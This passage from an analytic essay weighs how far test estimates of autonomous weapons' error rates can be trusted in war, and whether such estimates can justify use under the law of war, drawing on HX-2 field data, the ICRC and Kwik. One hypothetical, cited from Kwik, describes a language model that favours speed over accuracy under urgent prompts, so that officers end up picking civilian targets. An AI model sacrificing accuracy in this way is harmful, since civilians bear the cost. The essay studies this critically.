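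Militarnyi's *WELT* reports both Helsing's claim about its trials and a much lower figure from a Ukrainian document. Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* reports the view of Germany's top military officer. The American result comes from Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*.

| Setting | HX-2 hits |
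|---|---|
| Trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya, according to Helsing | Close to 100% |
| German military tests, 2025 | Over 90% |
| Front line in Ukraine | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| US Army exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | 15 of 17 (88%) |

If the true hit rate in Ukraine had been 90%, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 attempts would have been about 1 in 800,000, so bad luck can't explain the gap. With so few flights, though, the true rate could have been anywhere from 13% to 65%.

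The reports differ about the cause. Militarnyi mentions unstable video and limited target acquisition, while Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes the problems to Russian jamming. Both may be right, since jamming can disrupt video. The drones may also have differed from those in the trials. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports that, according to a German military presentation, some of the drones lacked promised AI features.

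The hit rate also depends on which drones count as attempts. Militarnyi cites a Bloomberg report that only 25% of the HX-2s in one set of front-line tests launched. If the 36% hit rate covers only drones that launched, and only 25% of those attempted had launched, about 9% of attempted launches would have ended in a hit. This is speculative because the two figures come from separate reports.

Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and did not provide a current hit rate. Soldiers in another unit reported a hit rate of about 80%, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, but that figure comes from Ukrainian state-owned media. Early field results can understate how well later versions perform. A Ukrainian sergeant told DW that Helsing's older HF-1 did poorly at first but has since hit more than half its targets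 in one area.

Results can change just as much between tests. DroneXL (2026) reports that Virtus, a munition from the German company Stark, missed its target in all four strike attempts during trials in October 2025. By December, German officials were citing a hit probability above 90%. A weapon with a 90% hit probability would miss all four attempts in only one of 10,000 such trials, so either the weapon or the test had probably changed. An official would need to know which of the two had changed before relying on the December figure.

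Two of Anduril's Altius drones failed in US Air Force tests in November 2025, according to Reuters. RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* says Ukraine's security service stopped using Altius drones in 2024 because of jamming, while the company says its drones struck a significant number of targets. Calculating a failure rate from either statement would require the number of launches.

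A successful demonstration can miss serious problems, as the US Navy's drone boats show. In April 2025 a Navy office praised a demonstration as a major step forward for the software controlling boats made by BlackSea. Reuters reports that within months one of the company's boats suddenly accelerated under tow and capsized the support boat. In another test, a drone boat stalled and a second one ran into it. A person familiar with both accidents blamed human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. Testing either system alone could have missed this communication problem.

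In a May 2025 exercise, more than a dozen drone boats automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The boats failed their mission, but stopping may have been the safest thing they could do.

None of these figures gives the rate of wrong engagements. The HX-2's nine misses in Ukraine might have landed in empty fields or hit houses. Even a munition that hits 95% of its targets could still attack many civilian vehicles.

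### Successes and missing records

Cases like the M85 and the Tornado can't show how often estimates fail, because investigators study them after something has gone wrong. If 90 of 100 weapons had accurate estimates and the other ten had estimates that were wrong by a factor of ten, researchers who studied only weapons that had caused a scandal might see only the ten inaccurate ones.

Some test results held up fairly well. In an exercise in Lithuania, the HX-2 scored 15 hits in 17 flights under jamming, which fits the German figure of over 90%, although this was not combat. Tests also ranked cluster bomblets correctly. Human Rights Watch gives a test failure rate of 5% to 23% for the M77, an older American type. Clearance officials in Lebanon thought 25% was realistic for all types together, most of them old American ones, and the M85 failed much less often than that. A test can therefore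 help in choosing between two weapons even if it underestimates how often both will fail.

Patriot also did well at its main job, intercepting ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. But the missiles were relatively slow, and even nine successes out of nine would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%. No public pre-war estimate exists to compare with this record.

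Much of the remaining evidence is secret. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Congress's audit agency did not release a public version of its classified 2025 study of Navy autonomous systems until June 2026 (Ceder 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*). Secrecy can hide accurate estimates as well as bad ones, so it isn't clear which way it biases the public record. No autonomous weapon has public records comparable to the mileage and crash data for driverless cars.

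An army could use its own records to calculate the ratio of field rate to estimated rate for every weapon it has fielded, including those that caused no trouble. Without those ratios, officials could at least check whether they would still approve the munition if its estimate were as wrong as the M85's. Its error rate would then be about 1 in 100, and in a campaign with 10,000 civilian vehicles there would be about 100 wrong attacks instead of ten.

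## Whether such estimates can justify using the weapon

If a bomblet with a mechanical fuze can fail about ten times as often in war as in tests, an army has reason to doubt any figure for a munition that finds its own targets. Sceptics can turn that doubt into an argument against using such weapons at all:

1. People may use a weapon only if they can foresee its effects well enough to apply the law of war.
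2. To foresee its effects, they need estimates that hold in the conditions of use.
3. For weapons with learned components, nobody can get such estimates beforehand.
4. So nobody may use these weapons.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the invented munition is acceptable must reject or weaken at least one of them. Three legal rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets, reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

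### How much a commander has to foresee

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, argues in detail for the first premise in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It considers each strike an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can judge the strike after that. A commander who launches the munition must therefore be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the search area and at any time during the flight, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers using a weapon equivalent to "blind firing" if people can't understand, predict or explain what it will do.

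The ICRC gives an example very close to the munition. It considers sending an autonomous weapon against troop carriers an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected" to trigger a strike. The example doesn't specify how likely that has to be. At 1 error per 1,000 civilian vehicles, the munition has a 3.9% chance of at least one wrong engagement on a mission with 40 of them, and a 98% chance over 100 such missions. A lawyer assessing each mission separately could therefore approve a weapon that one assessing the whole campaign would reject.

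One objection is that all weapons and soldiers involve uncertainty, since shells miss and frightened soldiers shoot the wrong people. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, points out that the law tolerates decisions made without certainty if they are reasonable. The ICRC also limits the duty to changes that are reasonably foreseeable, so its position is closer to Kwik's than it first appears.

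A gunner doesn't know exactly where a shell will land, but most shells land near the chosen point, so the gunner can check what is nearby. An autonomous anti-tank munition may mistakenly attack another object, possibly kilometres from any tank. Soldiers can make the same mistake, but each soldier has a legal duty to judge the target before firing, and the ICRC says people can't delegate that judgement to a machine.

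This is a good reason to ask more of a commander who launches the munition than of one who sends soldiers. But it doesn't show that the munition would kill more civilians. The ICRC says the duty to take precautions may require a commander to choose a non-autonomous weapon if that would reduce civilian harm. By the same logic, if a fair comparison showed that the munition made fewer wrong attacks than human crews, the duty would count in favour of using the munition.

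### Whether anything can replace the estimate

On the second premise, the ICRC is stricter than the sceptical argument requires. It says that people can know the behaviour of complex swarms only as probability distributions, and doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects on that basis. Taken literally, this would rule out such a swarm even if testers had measured its error rates perfectly. That seems too strict, since commanders also know where shells will land only as a probability distribution. A more defensible version is that an average over a whole campaign isn't enough, because the commander has to judge each attack at its particular place and time.

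An army might try to avoid estimating the probability of harmful behaviour by limiting the total harm, for example by launching a few single-use munitions where no strike could kill more than five people. This helps with proportionality, because the commander can compare the worst case with the military advantage. It doesn't solve the problem of distinction, because aiming at civilians is unlawful whatever the military advantage, and a smaller warhead doesn't make a weapon better at telling civilians from soldiers. A limit on harm can replace the estimate completely only where there are no civilians to hit.

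Another option is to judge the army by how carefully it prepared. Kwik imagines drones that kill several civilians because their software misreads a traditional clothing pattern seen from one particular angle. The reviewers had tested the drones on typical local clothing, but not from that angle. Kwik thinks the army appears to have met its legal obligations, so the deaths were a genuine accident.

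That is probably a fair way to decide whom to blame, but it is less useful for deciding whether to launch. The M85's testers fired more than 9,000 bomblets, and a commander who relied on their careful testing would still have expected far too few duds. Kwik also accepts that decision-makers need some minimum knowledge to make a reasonable choice. A careful process can therefore excuse an imprecise estimate, but somebody still has to judge that a wrong strike is unlikely enough to justify using the weapon.

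### What a narrow envelope can rescue

The tests under cloud and from new angles are good evidence for the third premise, and enemy action makes the problem worse. Kwik notes that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender can guard only against those it knows about. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that AI, particularly "non-deterministic" AI, increases unpredictability exponentially. That claim doesn't fit the invented munition well, because its network is frozen and the uncertainty is about which pictures it will receive.

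Engineers can reduce that uncertainty by simplifying the surroundings. Kwik gives the example of clear road signs for driverless cars, but thinks armies can probably simplify the surroundings only in areas they control almost completely. Some environments, such as the sea, are simpler to begin with. The ICRC reports that armies have typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always with a person able to intervene. The third premise is much weaker for uses like these.

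The main unknown for the munition is how often it would leave its operating envelope without anybody noticing. Suppose it wrongly attacks 0.05% of civilian vehicles inside the envelope. If nobody has tested it outside the envelope, the only safe assumption is that it would attack every civilian vehicle there. The table compares this with a case where tests have shown that it attacks at most 10% of civilian vehicles outside the envelope.

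| Share of encounters outside the envelope | Highest overall rate, outside untested | Highest overall rate, at most 10% outside |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.055% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.05% | 0.15% |

To be sure of an overall rate of 1 in 1,000 without any tests outside the envelope, the army would have to keep all but 1 in 2,000 encounters inside it. If tests supported the 10% figure, 1 in 200 could fall outside. By the zero-failure rule, that would take only 29 test encounters without a failure. But those encounters would have to represent whatever the munition might meet outside the envelope, including conditions that nobody has thought of.

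The ICRC wants new rules that would make the error rate less important. They would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The munition would meet the first condition. To meet the second, the commander would rely mainly on intelligence about who is in the area. If that intelligence were slightly wrong and five civilian vehicles remained, the chance of a wrong engagement per mission would be 0.5%, compared with 3.9% for 40 vehicles. If the error rate were also ten times the estimate, the chance would be 4.9% for five vehicles and 33% for 40.

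The restriction therefore protects civilians even when the estimate is bad, but it also stops the army from using the munition against tanks in inhabited villages. The sceptical argument is strong against a weapon that searches a busy town or keeps learning after launch, but much weaker against one that searches for tanks in an evacuated area. The ICRC's own proposals reflect this difference, since they would ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest.

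### Failures that nobody listed

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, which he called normal accidents, however carefully people design and run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways that are hard to see, and tightly coupled, meaning a problem in one part spreads before anybody can stop it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings didn't fit how they thought the plant could behave.

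*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies this theory to autonomous weapons. The theory is a problem for fault trees, because analysts can calculate the probability only of combinations of failures they have listed. A system with 30 parts has 435 possible pairs of failures and 4,060 possible sets of three.

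UNIDIR also warns that backup systems can cause accidents, partly because they add interactions and because people take more risks when they feel protected. Adding one safeguard to the 30 parts creates 30 new pairs and 435 new sets of three. Most of these will be harmless, but someone has to find the harmful ones.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres do dangerous work with fewer accidents than one might expect. Their staff train constantly, worry about small failures before they grow, and learn from mistakes. On this view, a well-run army could operate autonomous weapons safely too.

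UNIDIR doubts that these methods would transfer. They depend on people who can see a problem developing and correct it, whereas an autonomous weapon may be out of contact. Safety also competes with other goals in war. A commander may order radio silence to surprise the enemy, even though this stops the operator from monitoring the weapon. An army's staff also get less practice than air traffic controllers, who handle flights every day, because the army may use a particular munition for a few weeks and then not again for years.

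A weakness of the theory is that "inevitable" doesn't specify how often accidents happen. Even an accident that happens once in ten million missions is inevitable if the missions continue for long enough. An army could measure part of the problem from its own records. If 30 of every 100 past failures had causes that nobody had listed, the listed causes would explain only 70%, and the army could raise its next estimate by about 43% to account for the rest. This would correct the average, but it might miss a single unlisted failure far worse than the others.

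The theory also applies less to single-use munitions launched one at a time, because they are loosely coupled. A hundred munitions that share target reports and respond within seconds are much closer to the systems Perrow described.

### Learning from the first accidents

Kwik accepts that armies can't prevent every initial failure and concentrates on preventing repeats. Kwik proposes that reviewers keep reassessing a weapon as reports come in from the field, and that commanders change how they use it based on the same reports. Kwik presents this as good practice and says a strict reading of current law may not require it.

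In the example with the clothing pattern, several platoons in the same region had similar accidents during a month-long operation. Suppose the drones made one such mistake every three days, or ten in the month. If the army investigated the first mistake and changed its instructions within six days, there would be three instead of ten. To achieve this, the army would need a quick and honest report of the first mistake, but not a better estimate before the operation.

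Armies often lack clear, timely evidence that a system is making mistakes. In another of Kwik's examples, a language model helps officers analyse targets, and their urgent prompts lead it to favour speed over accuracy. The army learns only a month later, from an outside organisation's report, that many of the targets were civilian. Even with good reports, an army may not know whether one mistaken strike was bad luck or the start of a pattern.

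The moral objection is that the data come from harm to the first victims. People who join a drug trial agree to the risk, and doctors can stop the trial. The farmer on the tractor never agreed to the risk, and only other people can benefit from what the army learns. Kwik could reply that the army didn't intend the first death and that ignoring its cause would be worse. Both points are right, but they justify learning from accidents and don't justify the original decision to launch the weapon.

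The objection is strongest if an army tests less because it expects to learn in the field. Suppose it stops after 299 error-free encounters instead of 2,995, which saves about 135 flight hours. If the true error rate is 1 in 100, the munition will make about 27 wrong attacks in its next 2,700 encounters, which will be in the field. On a test range, the same errors would hurt nobody because the drone wouldn't carry a warhead. Kwik's proposal doesn't allow this shortcut, since it assumes the army has already completed all legally required testing, review and precautions.

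### The disputes of 2026

Political arguments in 2026 were partly about that shortcut. On 12 June, a week after the White House ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth. He warned that a revision that shortened testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked six questions about safeguards (Gallego, 2026). After an accident in an allied country, the United States could also lose its bases or overflight rights there, so an enemy would have a motive to cause such an accident deliberately. If so, past accident rates would underestimate the danger, and so would a severity estimate that counted only casualties.

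The letter doesn't specify how much testing would be enough. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* points out that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders would struggle to work this out.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill takes a middle position. According to the Arms Control Association, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, but would write the existing review process into law. It would require that people be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and that the weapons record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would help with the kind of learning Kwik proposes, but a munition that destroys itself in the attack would have to transmit them first, which it can't do if the enemy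 is jamming its radio. The draft would also ban autonomy and AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The final law may differ from this draft.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned a narrower version of the third premise. Early in the year, Dario Amodei said that frontier models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He was describing the models of the time, so better models could be reliable enough. The ICRC's objection to delegating legal judgement would still apply however reliable the models became. The Pentagon's testing manual still excludes generative AI, so it would be hard for either side to show whether a particular model was reliable enough.

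International talks on autonomous weapons ended without binding rules. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, met in Geneva, where seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal, and they did not agree to this one. On 21 November they told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

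Accounts differ slightly about who was responsible. Jurist names both the United States, which preferred voluntary rules, and Russia, which argued that existing law was sufficient. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked the negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. However, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement".

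The experts will have to decide what counts as too unpredictable. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects people can't "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, but it sets no numerical limit. Unless the agreement specifies which evidence is sufficient, two governments could disagree about whether the munition is legal based on the same 2,995 clean encounters.
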